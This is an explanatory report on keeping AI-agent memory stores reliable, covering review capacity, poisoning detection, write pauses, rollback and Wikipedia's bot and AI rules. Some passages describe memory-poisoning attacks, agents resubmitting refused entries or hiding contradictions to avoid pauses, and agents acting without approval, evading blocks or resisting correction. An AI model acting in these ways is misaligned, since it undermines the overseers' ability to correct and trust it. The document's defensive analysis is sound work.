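Human approval avoids some of the mistakes that models share, but people can review only so many entries. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 entries a day. If proposals arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, the average time from proposal to decision is 1 / (capacity − arrivals), measured in days:

| Proposals per day | Average time to a decision | Average number in the queue |
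|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps growing | Grows by 10 per day |

If reviewers can check 100 proposals a day, a 10% rise in proposals, from 90 to 99 a day, makes the wait ten times as long. Above 100, the queue never clears. Proposals can pass that limit quickly because adding agents is much easier than hiring reviewers. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that demands on oversight can outgrow people's ability to intervene.

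An automatic gate can reject the weakest proposals before human review. The better gate in the earlier example passes 66 out of 100, so it would reduce 150 proposals a day to 99. Write limits can also keep the number of new proposals below what reviewers can handle. If the queue still grows, reviewers can start with the entries that the most agents would read and leave the rest in private or team stores.

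Reviewers under pressure may work faster. A reviewer who handles 100 entries in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. If reviewers begin to approve nearly everything, they clear the queue but the check no longer has any benefit. Wilson suggests showing reviewers two or three proposals at a time during natural breaks in their work. Reviewers would also lose privileges if agents often flag the units they approved.

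Even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell whether an entry is true. Wilson says that reviewers can judge whether an entry looks correct, general and safe, but they can't recreate the conditions in which the agent made its observation. If a reviewer approved the risk-scoring entry, for example, that wouldn't show that anybody had measured the timeout again.

### What the checks can and can't test

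Checks work best on knowledge that has a clear and repeatable test. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can verify software and reveal errors quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person's assessment, and nobody can verify at the start that a long-term plan is the best one. A store can still share such judgements, but it should show who made them and why, without a confidence score that makes them look like test results.

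Rare events are hard to test for, even in software. If a fault occurs in one run out of 100, a test with 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing it, so a gate that requires the test to reproduce the fault would usually reject a true warning. Other lessons are too dangerous to test. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns from a damaging failure never to copy a service's trial configuration to the live system. That warning should be able to enter the store without anyone repeating the failure. A false warning of this kind usually does little harm, so the gate can require less evidence for it than for advice to do something risky.

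New findings that contradict the store are the hardest case for a consistency check, because they may be either mistakes or corrections. If 2% of a store's entries are out of date and agents misread the evidence 5% of the time, an observation that contradicts an entry has a 28% chance of being right. Most changes would therefore be mistakes if the gate accepted every contradiction, but rejecting them all would keep out the corrections the store needs.

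The gate should therefore hold the proposal and look for more evidence. If a second agent whose errors are independent of the first's reports the same thing, the chance that the finding is right rises to 88%, but it rises only to 38% if the second agent would repeat the first one's misreading 60% of the time. For the payments service, uploading a harmless 8 MB test file would settle the question faster than asking another model.

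## Detecting trouble, pausing writes and withdrawing entries

Even a good admission check lets in some false entries, and some true ones go out of date. People who run a store therefore need to notice when it is getting worse, stop agents from adding to the damage, and remove the entries that caused it.

### What to measure in a running store

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong:

- *Self-authored reads.* Software can log every entry that an agent retrieves and count how many the same model wrote. Counting reads tells an operator more than counting entries. If a tenth of the entries are self-authored but they make up half of what agents read, the loop is five times as strong as the store's contents suggest.
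- *Diversity of answers.* An operator can put the same open questions to the agents every week, ten times each. If pᵢ is the share of answers that choose option i, then 1/Σpᵢ² gives the effective number of different answers. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 3.3, while 90% and 10% give 1.2. The questions should have no single right answer, because agents that learn a fact ought to agree on it.
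- *Distance from outside evidence.* An entry that records a test or an outside document is at distance 0. Any other entry is one step further away than the most distant entry it relies on. If each rewrite keeps a claim intact 95% of the time, a claim at distance 10 has a 60% chance of still being intact.
- *Contradictions.* A rise may mean more errors or more reports of real changes. A fall isn't always good news, because copies of one error may have replaced every entry that disagreed with it. Contradictions between old entries and fresh observations are the most informative.
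- *Time from error to correction.* The average for corrected errors is too low, because it leaves out errors that nobody has found.

Reviewers can estimate how many errors are missing from that last average. When the number of false entries in the store is steady, it equals the number that arrive per day times the average number of days they stay. Suppose ten false entries arrive per day and the corrected ones had lasted 20 days on average. If that average held for all false entries, the store would contain about 200. If a random sample suggests there are 500, the true average is 50 days, and reviewers are missing the errors that last longest.

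Agents' results can also change because their tasks have changed, so a test has to separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) did this for office assistants with eight kinds of memory. The same agent with the same data had a substantially different safety record as its memory grew. Shuffling the material suggested that its amount and content mattered more than its order. A monitor could also detect the risk from the retrieved entries before the agent produced an answer. It had high recall, meaning it caught most of the risky cases, but a monitor with high recall can still raise many false alarms.

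### Why checks on single steps miss slow drift

A false entry often has no effect at first. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of poisoned memories, software writes to an agent's memory after each session and searches it before the next. A bad entry therefore can't affect the session that produced it, and a check of how the agent behaved in that session may find nothing wrong.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. According to the colleague's article, which the technology site Stuff reprinted, some attacks shifted an agent's behaviour slowly and others stayed dormant until triggered. Both kinds could pass single-step checks and show their effects only in later interactions. An agent's behaviour could also look worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack succeeded. The article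 gives no detection rates, and all the runs were attacks, but errors that build up by accident can also escape single-step checks.

Suppose agents add 500 entries a day and reviewers check 100 of them at random. Normally about five of the 100 are false. An alarm goes off if a daily sample contains at least 12 false entries, which happens by chance about once every 234 days. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the alarm almost certainly goes off on the first day. If it rises only to 7%, the alarm has a 38% chance of going off within ten days.

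Adding up the ten samples works much better. An alarm at 63 false entries out of 1,000 would go off by chance slightly less often than the daily alarm, but would have an 82% chance of catching the rise to 7%. The ten-day total reacts more slowly to a sudden jump, so an operator needs both alarms.

Software can also look for sequences of actions that suggest an attack. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) found that successful attacks had to make an agent look up a stored fact before it sent an email. Software can detect this sequence only if the lookup is a separate, visible step, which it isn't when the agent's software puts the whole memory file into the prompt.

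### A circuit breaker for writing

In software, a circuit breaker is code that stops calling a service after repeated failures, waits, and then lets a few trial calls through. In a shared store, it stops agents from writing when a measure of the store's health gets too bad. Its designer has to decide in advance what triggers it, how much writing it pauses, what agents may still read and when writing may restart.

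The trigger can be a threshold, such as 12 false entries in a daily sample, or a single event that should never happen, such as one agent deleting 50 entries in a minute.

A narrow pause is less disruptive than a broad one. If one agent wrote all the recent errors, the software can suspend that agent's writes. If the errors all concern the payments service, it can freeze the entries on that subject. Freezing the whole store makes sense only when nobody knows where the errors come from. Even then, agents can keep writing to their own notes or branches, so they keep what they learn and can share it later.

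While writes are paused, agents can still read and act on errors already in the store. The software could hide the suspect entries, label them, or show agents the last version of the store that reviewers trusted. That version would exclude newer errors, but also recent corrections. Reviewers must still be able to write during the pause so that they can repair the store.

Waiting doesn't repair a store, so writing shouldn't restart just because time has passed. It's better to restart once someone has found the cause and withdrawn the affected entries, and new samples look normal. Even then, a sudden restart would release all the entries agents had saved up. If agents produce 500 entries a day, a three-day pause leaves 1,500 waiting. If the store then accepts at most 600 a day while agents keep producing 500, the backlog takes 15 days to clear.

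The software also needs to keep a list of what it has refused. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that refuses an entry if a newer one has replaced it since the agent began its work. Some agents tried again, and because the second attempt started from the updated store, the software no longer detected that the old information was out of date. With three of the five language models tested, this let outdated entries past all nine memory systems compared. An agent that meets a pause could likewise resubmit the same claim under another name or to another part of the store.

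### Late alarms and false alarms

A sensitive trigger catches problems early but often stops agents for no reason. This table shows the choice for the daily samples of 100 entries:

| Alarm at this many false entries | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the error rate rises from 5% to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 days | 4 days |
| 10 | 35 days | 6 days |
| 11 | 87 days | 11 days |
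| 12 | 234 days | 21 days |

At a 7% error rate, agents add ten more false entries per day than before. A threshold of 12 instead of 9 therefore lets in about 175 more false entries on average, and agents may copy some of them. But a threshold of 9 also pauses writing about every two weeks when the error rate hasn't risen. If each of these pauses holds back a day's work, it delays 500 entries, 475 of them true.

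An operator can avoid some of this by responding in stages. If reviewers find nine false entries, they could check a few hundred more that day, and the operator would pause writes only if the larger sample gave a bad result. The extra checks take time that reviewers could have spent on new proposals.

### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

People may also change their behaviour because they know where the threshold is. At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index hit both limits on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

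The usual explanation is a magnet effect, in which investors hurried to sell while they still could as prices approached the limit, and their selling pushed the index to it. The two limits were also so close together that after the first pause, a further fall of about two percentage points was enough to end the day's trading. But the circuit breaker can't explain the whole fall. The regulator said the breaker was not the main cause, and Chinese shares kept falling that month without it.

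A shared store is only partly like a market. Investors could see the index and stood to lose money if they sold too late. Agents usually can't see the measure that triggers a pause, and they lose nothing if an entry waits. Still, a team with a deadline might hurry its agents' entries into the store if it expected a pause. An agent that had read the rules might also stop reporting contradictions to avoid pauses that would keep it from finishing its task. This would be worse than a rush, because the measure would improve while the store got worse. There is no good evidence yet on whether either happens.

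An operator who runs every agent can keep the exact threshold private. Companies that share a store will probably want to know the rules, so random samples are safer for them than counts of what agents choose to report. The Chinese case also suggests waiting to restart until the measure is well away from the level that would trigger the next pause.

### Finding the bad entry

Once writing has stopped, someone has to find out which entry caused the trouble. The log of retrieved entries lists the candidates. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour, instead of looking for suspicious text.

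The simplest way to measure this is to run the agent again without one of the entries and see whether the mistake disappears. Testing ten suspect entries takes ten more runs, or several times as many if the agent's output varies from run to run.

This method can fail in a store where agents copy one another. If two entries contain the same error, removing either one changes nothing because the agent still reads the other, so neither appears to be the cause. The software should therefore also try removing all the entries that share a source together. The method can also make one entry look like the sole cause of damage that requires several. *DriftGuard* cites an attack called MemCollusion, in which fragments that are harmless on their own do damage in combination, so removing any one of them may stop the damage.

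### Following what agents built on it

Suppose the bad entry is "The payments service rejects files over 5 MB", based on an upload that had failed for another reason. By the time anyone notices, three entries depend on it: an upload guide, a rule for splitting large files and a default setting. Each of those supports four more, so the false entry has 15 descendants.

Software that deletes by ancestry follows the provenance records from each entry to the entries based on it, and removes all 16. But suppose five of the 12 entries at the end of the chain also have another source, such as a separate test, that is enough to support them without the false entry. If the software keeps those five, it removes 11.

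A second source helps more if it supports an entry that others depend on. If the payments service's own manual recommends splitting large files, the splitting rule survives, and so do the four entries that depend on it.

The idea comes from truth-maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979 for programs that reason from assumptions they may later have to give up. Such a program stores each belief with its justifications, the sets of other beliefs that would support it. When the program drops a belief, it checks everything that depended on it and keeps whatever still has a valid justification. In 1986, Johan de Kleer proposed a version that lists, for each conclusion, the smallest sets of basic assumptions from which it follows. If an assumption turns out to be false, the program ignores every set that contains it, without retracing the reasoning. However, the number of sets can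 grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

Doyle also required that support never be circular, which is especially important for agents. Suppose the upload guide cites the splitting rule and a later version of the splitting rule cites the guide. Each seems to have a second source, but both come from the same failed upload. The software should keep an entry only if it can trace its other source to outside evidence without passing through the withdrawn entry.

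Doyle's justifications specified exactly which beliefs a conclusion needed, whereas an entry's list of parents usually shows only what the agent had read. If an entry has two parents, the list doesn't show whether the agent needed both or could have relied on either. Software that treats either parent as enough will keep some unsupported entries, and software that treats both as necessary will remove some good ones.

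Records can also have gaps. If one link in ten is missing at random, the software has a 90% chance of finding each of the three direct descendants and an 81% chance of finding each of the other 12. On average, it finds 12.4 of the 15 and leaves the rest in the store.

### Delete, re-derive or flag

The 11 entries without other support need different treatment depending on what they contain. The software can delete any that only repeat the false limit. A summary that also contains facts from good sources is worth rewriting from those sources. If nobody can yet tell whether an entry is wrong, it can stay in the store with a warning.

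MemTX permanently revokes beliefs, but hides summaries, user profiles and shared copies until an agent can rebuild them from what remains. It makes every descendant inactive, unlike the selective method in the worked example. If all 16 entries in that example were beliefs, MemTX would revoke them all, and agents would have to propose the five supported ones again.

Rewriting has drawbacks too. It takes at least one language model call per entry, and the model may make new mistakes. The software has to start at the source and correct each parent before the entries derived from it, because an entry rebuilt from an uncorrected parent would repeat the error.

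True entries that agents apply too widely need a narrower scope, not deletion. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested seven leading models in 105 scenarios with stored traits such as impatience or concern about cost. The traits affected how the agents used their tools even in tasks where those traits were irrelevant.

### Systems that make memory changes reversible

Two separate systems, MemTX and MemTxn, borrow from databases, which have long let programs undo a group of changes together.

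In MemTX, a new entry starts as tentative. Other agents normally can't read it until it passes checks of its evidence, dates, conflicts with existing entries and the state of its ancestors. While an entry is tentative, the software can also block irreversible actions, such as sending an email. If someone later withdraws the entry, the software traces its descendants.

Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 test cases, and then on 56 harder ones that mostly combined several problems. The table shows the share of cases that each system handled correctly:

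| Language model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best alternative | 56 harder cases: MemTX | 56 harder cases: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 82% | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 68% | 52% | 45% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94% | 83% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 81% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 93% | 77% |

The best evidence that withdrawal helps comes from tests that changed only that feature. When Li and colleagues added withdrawal to an existing system called Cordon, success on the 90 cases rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing it from MemTX lowered success by about 11 points.

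MemTX also prevented harm where its success rate was no better. In 24 simulated refund requests, no model using MemTX took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. With GPT-5.5, the version of Cordon that had matched MemTX on the main test completed only half of the requests and caused harm in a quarter. MemTX took about as long as the alternatives and used at most 14% more tokens.

Li and colleagues wrote the test cases around the failures MemTX is meant to prevent and reimplemented most of the competing systems themselves, so its lead may be smaller on other tests. In the harder cases, every system failed every time an agent copied private material into a shared summary without declaring the source. Withdrawal would also miss such a summary unless the software itself had recorded what the agent read.

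*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps every version of each entry and a list of which versions are current. It saves the list before a change and restores the whole list if something goes wrong. It can do this without links between entries, even if nobody knows which records the fault affected.

Cui and colleagues tested this on memories built from two collections of long conversations. They introduced faults that altered several records at once, then closed and reopened the database. MemTxn restored the complete list, whereas undoing the change to a single entry left a mixture of old and new versions. MemTxn also checks new entries against their sources. In one test, it accepted all 60 supported entries and rejected all 179 altered ones, while the best alternative accepted 49 of the altered ones. However, the check requires every word of the new value to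 appear in the cited text in the same order, so it would reject many accurate paraphrases.

MemTxn restores the list only after another program or a person reports a fault, and saving the list takes longer as the store grows. It also offers no guarantee when several agents write at the same time, as they normally do in a shared store.

### Expiry dates as a cheaper substitute

An expiry date removes errors without anyone having to find them, because agents stop seeing any entry that nobody has confirmed by that date. The software needs to store only a date for each entry, not a graph of sources.

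If reviewers have a 5% chance of catching a false entry in each round, the entry lasts 20 rounds on average. If every entry expires after ten rounds, that average falls to about eight, with no extra work for the reviewers.

A false entry can survive indefinitely if agents keep rewriting it before it expires and each new version gets a fresh expiry date. A new entry should therefore inherit the earliest expiry date among the entries it depends on, unless the agent adds new outside evidence.

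True entries also expire unless someone renews them. In a store with 1,000 entries and a 28-day limit, agents or reviewers have to renew about 36 entries a day to keep them all. If 95% are true, about 34 of those renewals only confirm correct entries. The limit would also remove advice about a task that comes up once a year. Expiry dates should depend on the subject: a day for a service failure, the next release for a file limit, and no date for a mathematical proof.

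An expired claim may still be true, so the store should distinguish expired claims from false ones. He and Yu give each claim a validity period and report separately whether it has expired and whether it has enough support. An agent can then retest an old claim instead of dismissing it.

### What rollback cannot reach

Rollback and withdrawal change only the operator's own store. Copies on public websites or in other companies' stores are outside what Reid and colleagues call an organisation's unilateral reach, so the operator can only ask others to remove them.

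Even within one company, an agent that read the false file limit last week may have saved it in its private notes, and can write it back to the shared store after the repair. The AI Village's agents resisted corrections from people, so a notice to each agent may not be enough. The software can keep a list of withdrawn claims and check new proposals against it. It can also use its log of reads to find every agent that retrieved the entry and, if the operator controls those agents' notes, correct them directly.

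Withdrawing an entry also doesn't remove it from models already trained on it. Systems such as ENGRAM, which move an agent's records into a model, can therefore turn an error that is easy to delete into one that may require retraining. Developers who plan to do this should wait before moving new entries into a model, so that reviewers have time to find mistakes while they are still easy to delete.

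Software also can't take back most actions. When MemTX withdraws an entry that led to a reversible action, it records that someone should undo the action but doesn't undo it. If the action was irreversible, such as a refund, it records the effect as "leaked". MemTX can also be too late to block an action. When Li and colleagues replayed the 56 harder cases with scripted actions, MemTX failed six. In four of those, a false result from a tool led the agent to take an irreversible action before it had submitted anything MemTX could check.

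### Good entries lost

Restoring an old version of the whole store removes more true entries than the other ways of withdrawing an error. If agents add 500 entries a day and someone discovers an error after ten days, going back to the version before the error removes 5,000 entries. At a 5% error rate, about 4,750 of them are true.

If the store keeps the removed versions, as MemTxn does, and has complete provenance records, the software can restore everything that didn't depend on the error. In the worked example, it could restore all but 16 of the 5,000 entries, or all but 11 if it also restores dependent entries that have other sources. With poor records, the operator has to choose between losing thousands of good entries and leaving unknown copies of the error in place. A sensible compromise is to restore the entries in stages, starting with those that have a direct source outside the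 store.

Even selective withdrawal removes some true entries. For example, splitting large files may be good advice because uploads often break off, even though the agent recommended it for the wrong reason. The store can keep such an entry as an untested suggestion, but agents can't rely on it until one of them tests it again.

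## Wikipedia as a working example of combined controls

Wikipedia has used most of these controls together for years. Almost anyone can edit it, and automated programs called bots have done so since 2002. Most bots follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. Volunteers set the policies for bots in public, and each language edition has its own.

### One bot's route to approval

For years, articles on English Wikipedia held hidden lists of links to their counterparts in other languages, and bots kept these lists up to date. The article "Japan", for example, linked to the French "Japon". By early 2013, Wikidata, a database that all the editions share, had taken over the job, and many of the old links were no longer needed. The task of a bot called Addbot was to delete them. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker,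 2017) describes how Addbot got permission. The general rules come from the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy.

1. *Operator.* A bot needs its own account, usually with "Bot" in the name, and its user page must identify the operator's account. The operator has to repair any damage the bot does. Addbot's operator was Adam Shoreland, who worked for the German chapter of the Wikimedia movement.
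2. *Request.* The operator describes the task precisely and links to discussions showing that editors want it. Shoreland filed his request on 14 February 2013. Addbot would delete a link only if Wikidata already had it.
3. *Trial.* The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, normally allows a short trial first, and the operator reviews the edits. The group can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks.
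4. *Approval.* Permission covers only the task in the request. Addbot got it within two days, but this was already the 32nd task Shoreland had requested for the bot.
5. *Flag.* A volunteer with special rights marks the account as a bot. This lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the standard list of recent changes.
6. *Speed.* By convention, a bot makes at most 20 edits per minute unless it has explicit approval for more. It should also run slowly enough for people to review its edits when necessary.
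7. *Stopping.* Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task. The policy also suggests a control page that the bot checks, so that other editors can switch it off.
8. *Undoing.* Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of each page, so editors can restore any of them.

Operators also state their planned editing speed in advance. In *Android Mouse Bot req3*, a Wikipedia bot approval request, the operator asked for seven edits per minute in a single run.

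Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots, with no major objections. It averaged about five per minute, a quarter of the usual maximum of 20. At that maximum, a bot makes 1,200 edits in an hour, while a person who needs a minute for each edit can check 60. Even at Addbot's slower pace, people could have checked only a sample, but a sample was enough because every edit followed the same rule. If 300 randomly chosen edits contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

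The policy keeps most decisions that need judgement away from bots. An unsupervised bot shouldn't even correct spelling, because the right correction can depend on context. The community makes exceptions for some tasks, such as removing vandalism, where it accepts some mistakes. Operators also need approval to create large numbers of pages, and editors have suggested that this means more than 25 or 50.

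Some of the policy resembles staged sharing. A bot that edits only its operator's user pages needs no approval, as long as it isn't disruptive. An operator who wants to create many articles can put them in a volunteer project's workspace, where people review each one before moving it into the encyclopedia. The operator still needs approval, but the community may be more willing to give it.

### Bots that undo each other's edits

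In the edit log, Addbot's cleanup looks like a fight with dozens of other bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues, in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), used such reversals to study bots on Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. They found that bots often undid each other's edits, sometimes for years. These exchanges lasted longer than those between people and were more often mutual.

Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis, but also examined cases in context and sorted the reversals by the comments attached to the edits. They concluded that the overwhelming majority of the reversals were routine and productive work. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, so he wasn't a neutral party, but they published their data and code so others could check the result.

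Some bots do conflict. Their operators may disagree about whether to remove images that lack a proper copyright rationale, or about what counts as a proper rationale. In the log, either dispute would look much like a cleanup. Repeated reversals are better evidence of conflict than a single one, so the operator of an agents' store should count how often the same two writers undo each other's changes to the same entry.

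The comments were useful because Wikipedia requires bots to write informative descriptions of their edits. A fixed-rule bot can use a description that its operator wrote and tested. An agent's own account of its edit is less reliable, so reviewers would also need provenance records.

### Review before publication in 17 editions

Wikipedia normally publishes edits immediately, and any corrections come later. Some editions instead use FlaggedRevs, software that holds back edits by newcomers and people without accounts. Readers see the last approved version until a trusted volunteer publishes the edit, changes it or rejects it. German Wikipedia automatically trusts account holders once they have made 300 edits and 30 comments.

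Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions for 12 months before and after each one introduced FlaggedRevs. They measured outcomes in standard deviations within each edition, which kept the largest editions from dominating the result. Their model was:

Y = β₀ + β_w(wiki × time) + β₁(on) + β₂(on × time) + ε

Y is the outcome in a given month, and "on" is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β_w gives each edition its own trend, β₁ measures a sudden jump when the software comes in, β₂ measures a change in the trend, and ε is the remaining error. The estimates of β₁ were:

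| Outcome | People without accounts | First-time account holders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| Share of edits that editors rejected | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Number of edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The first row shows a very large effect, but it is almost automatic because the software hides edits until someone has reviewed them. None of the changes in the second row is statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that newcomers wrote better edits when they faced review. One likely reason is that FlaggedRevs doesn't tell people whether reviewers accepted their work, so they have little to learn from.

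People without accounts made fewer edits after the change. Tran and colleagues say this result isn't significant after correcting for multiple tests, but its p-value of 0.003 is below their stated threshold of 0.00625. The total number of edits also seemed to level off, though the change in trend narrowly missed significance. The study could reliably detect only sudden changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller losses.

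The change had very little effect on whether newcomers returned. Before it, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared came back to edit again within 60 days. Afterwards, the rate fell by 2%. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a second visit within 60 days is a low bar, so the study doesn't show whether these people became regular editors.

The wait for review varied far more. German Wikipedia had nearly 20,000 reviewers, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. Since 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation has refused to install FlaggedRevs on further editions because of technical problems and the staff time needed to set it up and maintain it.

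### The rules on language models in late 2026

English Wikipedia has tightened its rules on text from language models. In August 2025, administrators gained the power to delete a new page without discussion if it showed signs of unreviewed model output. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* lists these signs, which include nonsensical citations and references to sources that don't exist. In November, Wikipedia added a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

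Since 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has prohibited editors from using them to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) gives slightly later wording that narrows this to "basic copyedits". Editors may also use models to translate articles from other editions, under separate rules. The guideline requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions, because some people write like language models.

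*Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that editors extended quick deletion to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" in August 2026, although it remains unclear how the rule applies to code. Since late September, Wikipedia has also warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's metadata.

Other editions have followed. KultureGeek's *Wikipédia en français interdit désormais l'IA générative pour rédiger des articles* reports that in September 2026, 92% of 113 voters approved a ban on writing French Wikipedia articles with generative AI. The ban also covers discussions between editors, but experienced editors can still use a model to summarise a source they have read. UA.News' *Ukrainian Wikipedia has banned the creation and editing of articles using AI* describes a similar ban, with exceptions for proofreading, finding sources and translation by people fluent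 in both languages.

### Why editors chose a ban

The main reason is that the text often doesn't meet Wikipedia's requirement that readers be able to verify it. Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, says that models now invent far fewer references because they can search for real ones. But in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, she calls citations that don't support the text "extremely commonplace". These are harder to catch than invented references because a reviewer has to open and read the source.

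Editors also worry about volume. A model can write an article in minutes, while a volunteer may need much longer to check it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said reports about AI-generated text were overwhelming people. In Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Lebleu says an agent can work 24 hours a day and cause more disruption than a person could, even with a language model.

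Apart from concerns about accuracy, many editors value an encyclopedia written by people, and Lebleu wants to preserve a "purely human-written corpus". Developers train language models on Wikipedia, so preserving it would also protect a supply of human text for later models.

It is too early to tell how well the ban works. Lebleu reports that the detector Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. The full ban began only on 20 March, so it can't explain much of this fall. The narrower rule from November may have helped, but Lebleu acknowledges that text from newer models may also be harder to detect.

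Detection takes volunteers' time too. Diff's *Notes from the Wiki AI Pre-Conference* (2026) describes AIlog, a tool that flags edit comments that seem machine-written. Its developer estimated that a new editor tries to add a model's text to English Wikipedia roughly every half hour, and that about 55% of the tool's flags are false alarms. If the tool caught all 48 such editors a day, volunteers would have to check about 107 flags to find them.

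### The agent that editors barred in March 2026

Two weeks before the full ban, volunteers caught an agent writing articles by itself. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the incident. The agent, whose account had the same name, ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw. It created several articles in the first week of March, including one on Long Bets. According to Gizmodo, its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but the agent chose the articles and made its changes without human approval.

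Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed what it was and promised to verify everything it added. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account.

Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk page. A few days later, an editor asked about the agent's purpose, and it replied there at length. Someone posted the string again, but this time it had no effect, and an editor found evidence that the operator had since changed the agent's code. After the agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, they blocked it from the talk page as well.

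The string failed because it depended on the agent's software, which the operator could change, whereas Wikipedia's own servers enforced the block. A store that agents write to should likewise be able to block an agent's writes without the agent's cooperation.

The bot policy covers programs that edit without further human decisions, whatever their speed. The Wikipedian still sees a gap in the rules, because editors developed them for fast bots and this agent worked at a human pace. The bigger gap is in enforcement, since a slow agent that doesn't identify itself is hard to notice. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and routed its traffic through home internet connections.

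### The case for sourced machine contributions

In 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent defends its edits by saying they "cited verifiable sources". The Wikipedian calls the Long Bets article a competent summary. If an article is accurate and its sources support it, deleting it because of who wrote it deprives readers of something useful, but someone still has to compare the text with its sources.

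The evidence is better for letting machines draft and people decide. Diff reports that a translation service called MinT helped the editions in Indian languages grow from 11,000 to 59,000 articles in three years. Editors deleted these translations less often than articles written from scratch. This may be partly because the originals had already survived in another edition, so the lower deletion rate doesn't prove the translations were accurate.

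Small editions could gain the most from such help, but they have the fewest people to check it. Gujarati has about fifty million speakers, but its Wikipedia has 30,000 articles, three administrators and 84 monthly active editors. Processing a sentence in Hindi also costs two to three times as much as in English, because models split Indian scripts into more tokens.

Models can also look for mistakes without editing anything. One editor asked GPT-5 to check the article featured on Wikipedia's front page each day, and it flagged 56 possible errors in a month. Editors can check each suggestion against the source, and a wrong one does no damage unless someone acts on it. This use is compatible with the position of Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, who objects to letting AI edit articles directly because invented facts remain a serious problem, even though newer models produce fewer of them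 (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

### What would carry over to a store written by agents

A company could copy much of the bot process almost unchanged. It could give each agent its own account and a named operator, approve specific tasks after a trial, keep old versions, and block an agent when something goes wrong. This would be easier than on Wikipedia because the company controls all the accounts.

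Some of Wikipedia's rules would need changing. Wikipedia hides b
edits from the standard list of recent changes, which helps people watch for problems in human edits. In a store where agents write nearly everything, the same setting would leave the list almost empty. Hiding only low-risk edits, such as formatting changes, would make more sense.

Approval by task also works less well for agents that exercise judgement. Addbot would probably have repeated any mistake in the same way, so its operator could have corrected one rule and undone the affected edits. An agent that writes lessons on many subjects can make a different mistake each time, so a successful trial is weaker evidence of what it will write next, especially if the operator later changes the model. The company should repeat the trial after such a change. Wikipedia lets a bot's approval lapse if both the bot and its operator have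 been inactive for two years, but that rule would not apply when an active bot gets a new model.

Trust based on the number of edits won't carry over to agents either. A person who makes 300 useful edits has invested time and has a reputation to lose. An agent working at 20 edits per minute would make 300 in 15 minutes, and on an open site its operator could start again under another name. Trust should depend on how many of an agent's entries pass random checks, and it should apply to the operator as well as the account.

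Review before publication causes delays, but these won't discourage agents the way they may discourage people. It also needs enough reviewers, as the Russian edition's long waits suggest. Wikipedia's reviewers are volunteers who care about the encyclopedia, but few people are likely to volunteer to review a company's internal notes. The company would have to pay reviewers or let agents write less.

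Wikipedia also relies on human readers, who can correct mistakes. Agents can also flag errors, but an agent that finds a false entry while working on something else may just use it. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used was public too, so making a store public isn't enough if hardly anyone reads it. An operator therefore needs to assign people to read a random sample of entries, including those that no agent has questioned.
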